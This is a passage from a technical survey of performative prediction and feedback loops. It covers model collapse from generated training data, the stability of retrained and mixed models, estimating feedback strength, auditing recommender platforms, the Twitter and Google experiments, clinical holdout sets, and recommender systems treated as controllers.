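Language models enter a similar loop when their training data include text written by earlier models. Hardt treats human text as the stable signal. Let P* be the distribution of the next word (strictly, the next token) in human text, given the words before it, and P(t) the model's distribution after t rounds. If a share λ of the new training data comes from the latest model and the rest from people, a perfectly trained model satisfies

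P(t+1) − P* = λ (P(t) − P*)

The share of generated text corresponds to the feedback strength b. If 90 per cent of the text is generated, the difference from human text halves in about seven rounds and falls below 1 per cent of its initial size after 44.

The error still tends to zero if the human share shrinks over time, as long as the shares sum to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1 / (t + 1) of the original error remains after t rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the error tends to half its original size.

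Developers often keep old training data instead of replacing it. Suppose each round adds r units of human text and g units of generated text to a growing pool. The error then shrinks roughly as the number of rounds raised to the power −r / (r + g). With one part human text to nine parts generated text, the error shrinks as slowly as it did for the forecaster who averaged all past outcomes with b = 0.9.

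These formulas assume unlimited data in each round, which removes one of the main causes of model collapse. In Hardt's analysis, a model trained only on its own output never changes, but with finite samples it can lose rare words. A word that appears once in every thousand has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand words. A model that fits that sample exactly would never produce the word again, and without human text it could never relearn it. Similarly, the police in the urn model never return to an area that has lost its last ball. Keeping the original human text in the training pool protects against this, so that method may be safer, though it is slower. The analysis also treats human writing as fixed, although people who read a lot of generated text may start to write like it.

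### Stability by mixing models

All the convergence results so far restrict how people respond to the model. Farina and Perdomo remove this restriction by letting the platform choose at random among several models. They do so because real responses often change abruptly. For example, schools in Wisconsin may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can change a student's prospects.

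In an example from the 2020 paper with such a jump, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 if it is lower. No single prediction is stable, as in the Holmes and Moriarty problem, and retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the platform starts at 1 and instead retrains on all past outcomes, its next predictions are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, .... The predictions approach 1/2 while the outcomes keep alternating.

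Farina and Perdomo call a mixture of models stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. In the example, a mixture of the predictions so far becomes stable in the limit, because no fixed number fits an even mix of zeros and ones better than 1/2 does.

The general proof uses regret, a standard measure in online learning. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. Many algorithms, including gradient descent on convex losses, guarantee that regret per round tends to zero even if an adversary chooses each data point after seeing the current model. This guarantee therefore also holds when a population reacts to the model. Each observation is a random draw from the current model's own distribution, so the gap between observed and expected losses averages out. A uniform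 mixture of the T models is therefore stable in expectation, up to an error of regret divided by T.

This error shrinks like 1/√T for convex losses and like (log T)/T for strongly convex ones. The 2020 paper's finite-sample guarantee for retraining had required a number of observations that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Randomising also avoids a computational barrier, since finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard when εβ/γ is above 1. PPAD-hard problems are at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

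The proof also applies to several platforms that influence one another's data. An earlier condition, by Narang and colleagues, required the squared loop gains to sum to less than 1, so four platforms with gains of 0.5 violate it. With no-regret algorithms, the number of platforms doesn't matter. The same argument covers populations that remember every past model.

The result is this general because its definition of stability is modest. The result assumes a bounded range of models, although Farina and Perdomo present it as an explanation of why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback. If s = 5, b = 1.5 and the platform can predict at most 60 minutes, retraining on all past data drives the prediction up to 60, where the average outcome is 95. The model counts as stable because 60 is the permitted prediction closest to 95, even though feedback has pushed the prediction as high as the limit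 allows. For populations with memory, the definition compares the platform's predictions with those of a fixed model scored on the recorded data, not on the data people would have produced if the platform had used that model all along.

Perdomo uses a related argument to obtain the forecasts that match outcomes on average. These forecasts can also satisfy multicalibration, a much stronger requirement that they match average outcomes within each of many groups and at each forecast value. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, Perdomo proves that forecasts meeting a suitable set of these conditions are also performatively stable. But in some cases, forecasts meet every condition of this kind and still have the highest performative risk.

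The coin with m = 0 and e = 0.75 is such a case. At the stable point, the model predicts 1/2 and heads comes up half the time, whatever x is. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but explain none of the variation in the outcomes. With θ = 0.5, the model would predict heads with certainty when x = 1 and be right 87.5 per cent of the time, which would halve the loss from 0.25 to 0.125. A log recorded at θ = 0 contains no evidence that this improvement is possible, because it looks exactly like the log of an ordinary fair coin.

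## Measuring how strongly a deployed model moves its data, 2021–2026

A platform whose predictions have settled is in the same position as the analyst of that coin. In the running example, a prediction of 4 with an average outcome of 4 fits every s and b for which s + 4b = 4. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data there never contradict the model.

To find b, the platform needs outcomes under at least two predictions, such as the 0 and 2 of the early rounds, which gave a slope of 0.5. If individual outcomes have standard deviation σ and each deployment yields n of them, then

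standard error of b = √2 σ / (√n × distance between the predictions)

With σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.007 for predictions of 0 and 2, but about 0.28 for predictions of 3.9 and 3.95. With the second pair, the platform could hardly distinguish b = 0.5 from zero, and it would need 16 million outcomes per deployment to match the precision of the first pair.

### Excitation dies out as the loop settles

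Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between successive predictions by b, so the data become less informative as the predictions improve.

| Predictions compared | Distance | Standard error of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0.007 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 3 and 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.028 |
| 3.5 and 3.75 | 0.25 | 0.057 |
| 3.75 and 3.875 | 0.125 | 0.113 |

Pooling all the rounds reduces the standard error, but if the predictions follow this path exactly, the error never falls below about 0.002, however long the loop runs. The same problem occurs in self-tuning controllers when their gains settle too quickly.

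In practice the predictions keep changing slightly, because an average of 10,000 outcomes has a random error of about 0.01, which becomes part of the next prediction. The platform can regress each round's average on the prediction it deployed, and over T rounds near the resting point the standard error of the slope is about √((1 − b²) / T). This doesn't depend on the number of viewers per round, because a larger audience makes the averages more precise but also makes the predictions vary less. After 100 rounds the standard error is still 0.087. If the platform instead split the same million viewings evenly between predictions of 3 and 5, the standard error would be 0.001.

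### Recovering b from two rounds of retraining

Hardt shows that two consecutive rounds are enough if each has unlimited data and the audience's response stays the same. With his penalty δ, the retrained prediction is

p(t+1) = (s + b p(t)) / (1 + δ)

Subtracting this equation from the same equation one round later removes s:

p(t+2) − p(t+1) = [b / (1 + δ)] × [p(t+1) − p(t)]

The platform knows δ, so it can calculate b from the ratio of the two changes, and then s as (1 + δ) p(t+1) − b p(t). If the predictions are 0, 2 and 3 and there is no penalty, b is 1/2 and s is 2. The platform can then deploy the resting point, 4, without further rounds.

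The method also works when retraining diverges. With s = 5 and b = −1.5, the successive predictions 1.9, 2.15 and 1.775 move away from the correct forecast of 2. The changes between them are 0.25 and −0.375, and their ratio gives b = −1.5. Substituting b back gives s = 5, so the correct forecast is s / (1 − b) = 2. After publishing two wrong forecasts, a forecaster facing a linear response can therefore find the correct one, which Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved exists.

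For a catalogue of videos with the same b, Hardt's formula amounts to regressing each video's latest change on its previous change. If b differs between videos, the platform can take the ratio for each video separately, provided its prediction has changed.

With limited data, the method has to start far from the resting point. Suppose the prediction is exactly 4, and the next two averages have sampling errors e₁ and e₂. The predictions are then 4, 4 + e₁ and 4 + 0.5e₁ + e₂, and the ratio of the changes is

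(e₂ − 0.5e₁) / e₁ = −0.5 + e₂/e₁

Half of all estimates are therefore below −0.5, although the true b is 0.5. The bias arises because e₁ raises the first change and lowers the second. A larger sample shrinks both errors equally, so their ratio varies just as much.

Drift in the environment causes a different error. Suppose s rises from 2 to 2.4 between the rounds because the school holidays begin. The predictions are 0, 2 and 3.4, so the platform calculates a b of 0.7 and a resting point of 6.7, although the true resting point is now 4.8. The error in b is the change in s divided by the first change in the prediction, here 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. If the prediction had moved by only 0.05, the same change in s would have caused an error of 8. A change in b between the rounds also distorts the estimate in proportion to the size of the prediction.

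Adding viewers does not reduce this error because the holidays affect all of them, but adding videos can if the drift is unrelated to the changes in their predictions. If the drift is related to those changes, Hardt's method requires assumptions about how s and b evolve. A platform can avoid these assumptions by deploying two predictions at the same time to random halves of its audience.

### Predictions as an input to a second model

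Most deployed models make a different prediction for each person, based on features such as viewing history. These features may affect the outcome directly as well as through the prediction. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) studied when the two effects can be separated using logged data. They fit a second model that takes both the features and the recorded prediction as inputs. This second model can then estimate outcomes under an undeployed model.

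Measuring this influence requires a record of the platform's predictions, because a model fitted only to features and outcomes includes the influence of whichever predictor was running in its estimates. For squared loss and linear influence, that model's extra loss under a new predictor is b² times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions. In the running example, where b = 0.5, a model fitted while the platform predicted 4 predicts an average outcome of 4. If the platform then deploys a prediction of 6, the average outcome is 5, and the extra loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1.

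Recording a model's predictions is often not enough to measure their effect. Suppose the outcome is αx + bŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ the prediction, and the deployed model always sets ŷ = 2x. The outcome is then (α + 2b)x, so the log determines α + 2b but not α or b separately. A thermostat without memory creates the same ambiguity by holding a combination of recorded variables at zero. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of a prediction is not identifiable in general when the prediction is a fixed function of the features, and they describe three situations in which it is identifiable.

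Randomising predictions serves the same purpose as adding an outside signal to the furnace's fuel supply. With noise that can take any value, such as the Laplace noise that some systems add to protect privacy, the analyst can identify the effect of every possible prediction. Noise with a limited range allows this only for predictions within that range. Random errors in the features can also help, much as noise inside a controller does. For example, a college may predict performance from a test score that measures ability imperfectly. To use such errors, the analyst needs to know how they arise.

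A fixed prediction rule can reveal how predictions affect outcomes if the rule is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. For example, if ŷ = x² + x and the analyst assumes that x has only a linear direct effect, then any curvature in the outcomes must come from the prediction. Identifying a simple plant under a complex controller relies on the same kind of assumption. If x had a curved direct effect and the prediction had no effect, the log could look exactly the same.

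Retraining also removes this source of information. Suppose the direct effect is x and b is 0.5. A prediction that starts as x² + x becomes 0.5x² + 1.5x after one retraining and 0.25x² + 1.75x after two, and it approaches 2x. The x² term halves each round. At the stable point the prediction is proportional to the direct effect, so the two again cannot be separated.

Decisions with a cutoff remain useful for measuring the effect of a decision after retraining. A bank might approve only applicants who score above 600. Applicants with scores of 599 and 601 are nearly alike, so a jump in their outcomes at the cutoff measures the effect of the decision. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. An on–off thermostat, which switches the fuel abruptly at a set temperature, allows a similar comparison. To extend the result to applicants far from the cutoff, the analyst has to assume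 that the decision and the features have separate effects that add up.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census data with simulated feedback. When the effect could not be identified from the log, including the prediction as an input made the second model worse at forecasting outcomes under a new predictor. Including it worked well in each of the three favourable situations. They still recommend using such estimates for small changes to the deployed model, because estimates for larger changes depend more on the assumptions.

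### Nearby models and fitted maps

A platform that only wants a better model may not need to estimate the whole distribution map. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods, including work by Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), that deploy slightly different models and use the differences in their results to find a direction of improvement. Estimating a slope from these differences alone takes at least one extra deployment per parameter, which is impractical for a large model unless the platform restricts itself to a few directions. Iterative feedback tuning also measures a slope near the current controller, but the number of experiments it needs does not grow with the number of parameters.

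Spacing the models more closely reduces the bias in the estimated slope but increases the noise. Suppose the slope b changes by 0.1 for each minute added to the prediction. Comparing predictions of 4 and 4 + h minutes then misstates the slope at 4 by 0.05h, while the standard error with 10,000 outcomes for each prediction is 0.014 / h. At a spacing of half a minute, the bias and standard error are similar, at 0.025 and 0.028.

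Knowing a limit on b is sometimes enough to rule out a model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) that uses data from one deployment to judge untried models. In the running example, suppose the platform knows that b lies between −0.6 and 0.6. From the log at 4, it can infer that a prediction of 5 would produce an average between 3.4 and 4.6. The prediction would be at least 0.4 too high, so the platform can rule it out without exposing anyone to it.

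The remaining option is to fit a distribution map and treat it as exact, as in Miller and colleagues' certainty-equivalence approach. Hardt lists work by Lin and Zrnic (2024) among such plug-in methods.

In the coin example from the previous section, fitting a map of the wrong form can lead to a worse choice of θ than ordinary retraining. Deploying θ = 0 and θ = 0.1 produces biases of 0.1 and 0.125. A linear map fitted to these results implies that the optimal θ is 0.2. But suppose the bias stops growing at 0.125 because the forecast cannot influence people any further. The loss at θ = 0.2 is then 0.24, while ordinary retraining would have settled at θ = 0.125 with a loss of about 0.234. A third deployment at θ = 0.2 would reveal the error, because the bias would be 0.125 instead of the 0.15 that the fitted map predicts.

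### A test signal for drift

A platform may want to know whether its model influences its data at all before estimating how strongly. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this. Suppose messages that pass a spam filter encourage their senders to write more of the same kind. For a fixed period, the test lets through messages in one range of a feature, such as length, and blocks the others. It then keeps swapping the two groups on a schedule. If the filter influences what people send, the frequency of each kind of message should rise and fall with the schedule. Drift from outside causes is unlikely to follow the same pattern. For the same reason, engineers use input signals that switch between two levels.

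In simulations with 100,000 cases per run, the test detected feedback more easily when the periods between swaps were longer and when a smaller share of cases received ordinary predictions. False alarms occurred in up to 20 per cent of runs, although the statistical test used a threshold of 1 per cent, so a single positive result would be weak evidence. Running the test can also give cases incorrect predictions, because the schedule determines which prediction each case receives.

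### The platform as a controller

An outside auditor usually cannot alter a platform's recommendations. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked when an auditor could measure a platform's influence from ordinary records. They defined the steerability of consumption as how much average consumption would change if the platform took one action instead of another. When the action is setting a price, steerability corresponds to the price elasticity of demand.

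Let x(t) be the hours someone watches in week t, and u(t) the number of videos the platform recommends. Both can also be lists of numbers, one for each type of video. The model is

x(t) = f(x(t−1)) + g(u(t−1)) + ξ(t)

u(t) = h(x(t)) + r(u(t−1))

The function f describes habit, and g describes the effect of recommendations, which the auditor wants to know. The shocks ξ might come from news events or new trends. The platform is the controller. It responds to viewing through h and carries over part of its previous action through r, perhaps to avoid overreacting to one unusual week. It adds no randomness of its own.

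An auditor could compare people who watched equally much last week but received different recommendations. This requires overlap, meaning that people with any given amount of past viewing could have received any of the recommendations under study. Cheng and colleagues noticed that overlap is possible even if the platform calculates its recommendations from past viewing and past recommendations, because the auditor needs to hold only last week's viewing fixed, not the whole history. Earlier shocks can therefore supply the variation.

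Suppose a shock made one person watch more than usual two weeks ago. The platform recommended more videos to her that week, and part of that increase carried over into last week's recommendations. A second shock last week brought her viewing back to the same level as someone else's. The two people have the same recent viewing but different recommendations, so the auditor can compare them. With only one shock, viewing and recommendations would generally move together.

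Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two consecutive weeks are sufficient if the platform is responsive, and that one shock is not sufficient in general. A platform is responsive if changes in viewing can move the carried-over part of its next action to any value, and if small changes in viewing move that part in as many independent directions as the numbers of viewing measures and actions allow. With one kind of video and linear equations, the platform is responsive exactly when h and r both have nonzero slopes.

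For linear systems, the auditor can use a longer record instead of a second shock. Suppose that, measured as deviations from their usual levels,

x(t) = 0.6 x(t−1) + 0.2 u(t−1) + ξ(t)

u(t) = x(t) + 0.5 u(t−1)

A news event makes someone watch one extra hour in week 0. The last column shows a rival explanation, in which habit has a coefficient of 0.8 and recommendations have no effect.

| Week | Extra recommendations | Extra hours watched | Extra hours under the rival explanation |
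|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Both explanations fit week 1. In week 2 the person watches 0.10 hours more than the rival explanation predicts. Of the 1.3 extra recommendations in week 1, the platform made 0.8 in response to that week's viewing and carried over 0.5 from the week before. The effect per recommendation is therefore 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2 hours. Cheng and colleagues proposed a two-stage regression that makes the same calculation from many people's noisy records. If the platform carried over only 5 per cent of its previous action, the difference in week 2 would be 0.01 hours, and the auditor would need about a hundred times as many people to get the same precision.

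If the platform carried nothing over, the second week would be uninformative too. The platform would then be a controller without memory, and Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung showed in 1975 that this plant cannot be identified under such a simple controller. Their condition depends on how many of its own past actions the controller uses. One is enough here because the plant also responds to one past action. In this simple linear case, the responsiveness condition therefore agrees with their older condition on the controller's complexity.

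When there are several actions, Cheng and colleagues require a matrix built from the coefficients of h and r to have full row rank. They compare this with Kalman's test for whether an engineer can steer a plant to any state. Here the platform is the system being steered, and the question is whether some pattern of viewing could bring it to any set of recommendations.

The 2023 version of the paper describes the task as a system identification problem that differs from the standard kind because the auditor does not choose the actions. Cheng and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that uses the structure of time to establish identifiability in this way. But control engineers had done so for linear systems in the 1970s, including with logs that contain no outside signal. Cheng and colleagues go further by allowing nonlinear responses and using short records from many people instead of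 one long record.

The nonlinear theorem assumes that shocks can push consumption to any value. Viewing time cannot be negative, so this assumption can hold only approximately. The linear theorem assumes much less, but both theorems depend on how long effects last. For example, a model in which habits last two weeks, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1, and recommendations have no effect would reproduce all three weeks of viewing in the table.

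Both theorems also assume that shocks in different weeks are independent, though Cheng and colleagues mention a weaker alternative. Suppose recommendations have no effect, habit has a coefficient of 0.6, and a fifth of each shock persists into the next week. A one-hour shock then adds 1, 0.8 and 0.52 hours of viewing in successive weeks. An auditor who assumed independent shocks would calculate an effect of −0.24 hours per recommendation instead of zero.

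Cheng and colleagues tested a simpler estimator, which compares people with the same recent history, on a simulated recommender. The simulated users rated a topic one point higher if it had appeared in their last three recommendations. For one user and topic, the estimated average rating was 4.74, close to the true value of about 4.76, even though the analysis assumed only one step of memory. With the correct three steps, 4 of the 27 combinations of history and action never occurred in 751 observations, so the estimator had no value for them. Assuming too short a memory can therefore be useful if the resulting error is small compared with the problem of missing data.

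### Comparisons on Twitter

Methods based on ordinary logs also fail when people's choices depend on something the log doesn't record. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) measured this failure in four studies at Twitter, each with millions of users. The studies covered personalised push notifications, personalised emails, the algorithmic timeline and a filter for low-quality notifications.

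In each case, Twitter had randomly assigned some users to a control group that never received the feature. The others received it by default but could turn it off, and between 1 and 10 per cent did. Milli and colleagues first estimated the effect from the random assignment. They then ignored the control group and compared users who kept the feature with those who turned it off, as an analyst without an experiment would have to do.

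Comparing users who keep a feature with those who turn it off can badly misestimate its effect. Suppose 10 per cent of users turn the feature off when they have access to it, and spend 40 minutes a day on the platform with or without access. The other 90 per cent keep it on and spend 29 minutes, but would spend 28 without it. The group with access then averages 30.1 minutes and the control group 29.2. Dividing the difference of 0.9 minutes by the 90 per cent who kept the feature gives the correct effect for them, one minute. Comparing those who kept it with those who turned it off gives −11 minutes.

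Milli and colleagues tried a plain comparison and three standard adjustments, using up to twelve characteristics such as account age and number of followers. For notifications, emails and the timeline, every method estimated that personalisation reduced the time people spent on Twitter, whereas the experiments showed an increase. For the quality filter, the estimates had the right sign but overstated the reduction in blocked strangers by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

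Comparing the two groups on recorded characteristics, a common check, would not have revealed the problem. The groups looked similar on almost all of these characteristics after one of the adjustments, which weighted users by their estimated probability of keeping the feature. The difference that mattered was probably in preferences or habits that the characteristics did not capture.

Milli and colleagues argue that platforms give people control partly because nobody can model their preferences adequately. Yet statistical adjustments for confounding work only if the analyst has accounted for everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. In Cheng and colleagues' approach, an algorithm chooses the action from recorded data. Milli and colleagues' results do not test that approach directly, but they suggest what could happen if the viewing record omitted something that the algorithm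 or the viewer responded to.

### An experiment on someone else's search engine

Researchers can also randomise what people see without the platform's cooperation. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that chose at random, for every search, how to arrange the results before displaying them. In control terms, the extension added an outside signal between the controller and the plant, so the researchers didn't need access to the ranking algorithm or knowledge of how it worked.

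They wanted to measure performative power, which Hardt and colleagues defined in 2022. It is the largest change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause with any action in a given set, taking the size of each person's change and then averaging. In the running example, if the platform could raise or lower its prediction by up to one minute, its performative power over average watch time would be the absolute value of b, or 0.5 minutes. Averaging without first taking sizes can hide individual changes. If an action adds a minute for half the audience and removes a minute for the rest, the average effect is zero but the performative power is one minute. An experiment that measures average effects therefore gives a lower bound on performative power.

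More than 80 people used the extension over five months and made about 57,000 searches. On Google, swapping the first two results reduced clicks on the original top result by 42 per cent, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. In searches where Google normally showed advertisements or shopping boxes, combining these with a lower position reduced clicks by an average of 66 per cent. The estimated effects of ranking on Bing were larger, but less precise because participants used it less.

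The experiment was relevant to a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Google had moved competing services down the results, often by several places, and shown its own in prominent boxes. The measured reductions suggest that such changes could redirect a large share of clicks.

The number of searches makes the evidence look broader than it is, because they all came from eighty people who agreed to install an extension. Those people may not be typical, and repeated searches by one person provide less information about the wider population than searches by different people. The experiment measured only immediate clicks, not what happens when the search engine learns from the altered clicks or when people come to trust its ranking less. To obtain b, an analyst would also have to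 know how far a change in the predicted score moves a result up the page.

### Small changes for many people or large changes for few

Every randomised design exposes some people to a prediction that the platform would not otherwise choose. Suppose it gives n people a prediction of 4 and another n a prediction of 4 + h. The second prediction has an average error of 0.5h. To reach a standard error of SE when outcomes have a variance of 1, the platform needs n = 2 / (h² SE²) people in each group. The total extra squared error is then

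n × (0.5h)² = 0.5 / SE²

A standard error of 0.01 requires 5,000 units of squared error whatever the spacing h, so the platform can make a large change for a few people or a small one for many. The large change causes less total harm if the harm to each person is proportional to h, but more if it grows faster than h². How the harm is distributed may matter as much as its total, especially when people don't know they are in an experiment.

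The studies above burdened users differently. The search participants had installed the extension, and each rearrangement lasted for a single search. Twitter's control groups went without a feature for longer. Milli and colleagues note that critics object to experiments on online platforms partly because users have little opportunity to consent. Analyzing existing logs avoids experimenting on people, but a platform that relied on the estimates from Twitter's logs could have made a wrong decision for all its users. In lending, randomizing interest rates would directly affect people's finances, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulation currently prevents this.

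### Patients without a risk score

Medicine has some of the strongest reasons both for and against such designs. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) studies a score that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors can use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. The score needs updating as the population changes, but by then the outcomes reflect the treatment the old score prompted.

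In a deliberately exaggerated example, a group of patients has a 60 per cent risk under normal care and a 2 per cent risk if all of them take aspirin. The original score leads doctors to treat them all, so a new score trained on the results rates their risk at 2 per cent. This falsely reassures doctors, who then treat fewer of them, and the risk rises to 70 per cent, higher than with no score.

Retraining until the score is stable does not solve this problem, because doctors need to know what a patient's risk is before the score's influence on treatment changes it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention a patient whose risk is 50 per cent untreated and 10 per cent treated. A stable score might be 30 per cent and lead to treatment that lowers the risk to 30 per cent. The score would be accurate but would not show how much the patient needs treatment. In the running example's terms, doctors need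 the baseline s, not the resting point s / (1 − b).

The proposed solution is a holdout set, a random group of patients whom doctors treat as well as they can without calculating a score. Researchers then train the new score on this group. Unlike causal modelling of the treatment, this method works when nobody has recorded which treatments the score prompted. Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace the holdout set, because their low scores may be why doctors did not treat them.

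Comparing the holdout set with other patients also measures the effect of using the score, but not the effect of a low score. In the exaggerated example, the risk is 60 per cent without a score and 70 per cent with a falsely reassuring one, so withholding a prediction is different from issuing one of zero.

When researchers choose the size of the holdout set, they divide the harm between its members and everyone else. Suppose a health service sees 250,000 patients between updates, and each patient without a score has an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of an avoidable illness. Suppose also that a score trained on n patients causes an average of 0.1 / n extra cases for each person who receives it.

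| Size of holdout set | Extra cases in the holdout set | Extra cases among other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 1.2 | 21.2 |

Under these assumptions, the best size for the holdout set grows with the square root of the number of patients, so a larger health service can withhold the score from a smaller share of its patients. For pre-eclampsia, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated that a holdout set of about 10,000 would minimise the number of cases over time.

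They acknowledge that withholding a useful score looks ethically questionable, but argue that having no holdout set is often worse, since an inaccurate score then harms patients throughout the population. The argument is strongest when treatments go unrecorded and the score goes out of date quickly. If doctors record their treatments reliably, researchers may be able to account for them without withholding the score from anyone. Even where the holdout set reduces the total number of illnesses, its members bear a risk for the benefit of later patients, and the health service has to select new members for every update.

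## Deployed models analysed as controllers, 2023–2026

A holdout set opens the loop for a few patients by withholding the score from their doctors. To decide where else to open a loop, or how to steer it, an engineer would first identify every point where the model's decisions affect the data. Pagan and colleagues (2023) classified these points in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems*. A decision can change who is in the data, what those people are like, what the system records about them, what happens to them, or which outcomes reach the next training set.

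The earlier examples fall at different points on this map. The police in the urn model changed only which crimes were recorded, while the recommenders that Jiang and colleagues simulated changed viewers' tastes.

In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) adopt two of these loops and add content creators. Their model couples the recommender, its users and the creators, each with a state that changes in response to what the others do. For example, a user's opinion depends on her previous opinion and the last recommendation, and her clicks then change the recommender's state.

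One of their examples shows how a platform can lose a group of users. It starts with 495 users from Group 1 and 505 from Group 2. In each round, users get a recommendation with probability 0.4 in Group 1 and 0.5 in Group 2. Those who get none leave, and newcomers replace them in proportion to the groups' current shares. On average, Group 1's share x then follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1 x(t) (1 − x(t))

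This is the urn equation from predictive policing, with the difference in recommendation rates replacing the difference in crime rates. Group 1 falls below 10 per cent of users after 22 rounds and keeps shrinking. It would shrink even if it started with 90 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumption that newcomers resemble current users. If half of all newcomers came from each group, Group 1 would settle at 45 per cent.

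In the second loop, a user's opinion lies between 0 and 1 and moves part of the way towards each item she sees. The platform shows items of stance 1 to users above 0.5 and items of stance 0 to everyone else, so opinions move towards 1 or 0. De Pasquale and colleagues propose mixing in random items, which keeps opinions slightly away from these extremes. If a fifth of the items are random, the average item shown to someone above 0.5 has a stance of 0.9. Opinions therefore gather around 0.9 and 0.1, unless a run of contrary items moves someone past 0.5. The two groups in the simulation started only 0.2 apart on average.

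In the simulation, more random items also reduce engagement. But engagement there is the person's opinion multiplied by the item's stance, so it is zero when both are 0, even though the two match perfectly. The simulated trade-off is therefore a poor guide to the size of the trade-off on a real platform.

### Fairness over time

Creators can leave too. In another example, 210 viewers each see the work of one of three creators. The table gives the value of each creator's work to each kind of viewer.

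| Viewers | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 people) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A platform that gives everyone their best match shows Creator 2 only to Group 3, which is 4.8 per cent of the audience. In this model, creators shown to less than about 10 per cent of the audience usually leave. Once Creator 2 leaves, the value of Group 3's best match falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

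De Pasquale and colleagues compare two remedies. The first guarantees every creator a minimum share of the audience. With a minimum of 12 per cent, Creator 2 stays with probability 0.88, but the platform must show Creator 3 to 25 people who get nothing from it. The total value to viewers in that round falls from 189 to about 159. The second sets each creator's minimum in proportion to how much viewers value their work. It can give Creator 2 the same 12 per cent while Creator 3 gets less than one viewer, and the total is then about 181.

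De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness, when a platform optimises it over time, can improve the performance of the whole system. In this example it helps only Group 3. To keep Creator 2, the platform shows about 15 members of Group 2 something worth 0.4 to them instead of 0.9, which loses 7.6 units of value per round. Group 3 gains at most 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7. A smaller minimum audience for Creator 2 reduces the loss but makes Creator 2 more likely to leave, and no smaller minimum produces a net gain. A platform that maximised total value would therefore let Creator 2 go, however far ahead it planned. The minimum is justified only if one gives extra weight to Group 3's loss or counts effects outside the example. De Pasquale and colleagues mention two such effects. Creators may improve if they have an audience, and a creator with few viewers may be the only one to represent some point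 of view.

Their argument for spreading a fairness target over a longer period is stronger. Suppose a news site has 100 readers a day. Sports items are worth 0.9 to each reader on Saturday and 0.5 on Monday, and political items are worth the reverse. If sports must get at least 25 showings every day, the site loses 25 × 0.4 = 10 units of value on Monday. If sports must get at least 50 showings over the two days, the site loses nothing, because Saturday's ordinary ranking already gives them 100.

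To meet such a target without knowing the future, the platform can adjust its ranking as it goes:

adjusted score = predicted value + γ × shortfall

A group's shortfall is how far its exposure lags behind a steady pace towards its target, or zero if the group is ahead. If a group should have 1,000 showings by day 10 but has had only 300 by the end of day 4, its shortfall is 100. With γ = 0.002, its items gain 0.2 in ranking score. Engineers call a correction like this, in proportion to the shortfall, proportional control. Other researchers had proposed it as a rule of thumb, and De Pasquale and colleagues explain how it also follows from a standard optimisation method that penalises each missing unit of exposure.

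Someone has to choose this loop's reference value. De Pasquale and colleagues would choose it by optimising over months, using a function that describes how users and creators respond to the platform's policy. Their numbers are illustrative, so a real platform would first have to estimate that function. The predicted values in the ranking are also uncertain, because a creator with little past exposure may score low for lack of data.

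### Three errors in a neural controller

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, approaches the subject from robotics. A walking robot falls over without a controller, so an engineer who wants to train a neural network for it must record the data with an older controller running. The paper separates three errors that can follow:

- The closed-loop identification error arises during training. The old controller reacts to disturbances, so the network learns some of their effects as if they belonged to the plant.
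- The action error arises at deployment. The network's own actions move the plant into states that were rare or absent in the training data.
- The tracking error arises if the network keeps learning. The best parameters depend on the current states, so they move while the network is still adjusting to them.

An action error builds up over successive steps. If the network's output is wrong by a constant d and the plant carries a share φ of any deviation into the next step, the state ends up wrong by d / (1 − φ), which is five times d when φ is 0.8. The resting point in the running example, s / (1 − b), has the same form.

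Lippi tested the scheme on a simulated joint of the kind found in a wearable robot:

x(t+1) = 1.05 x(t) + 0.15 x(t)³ + u(t) + noise

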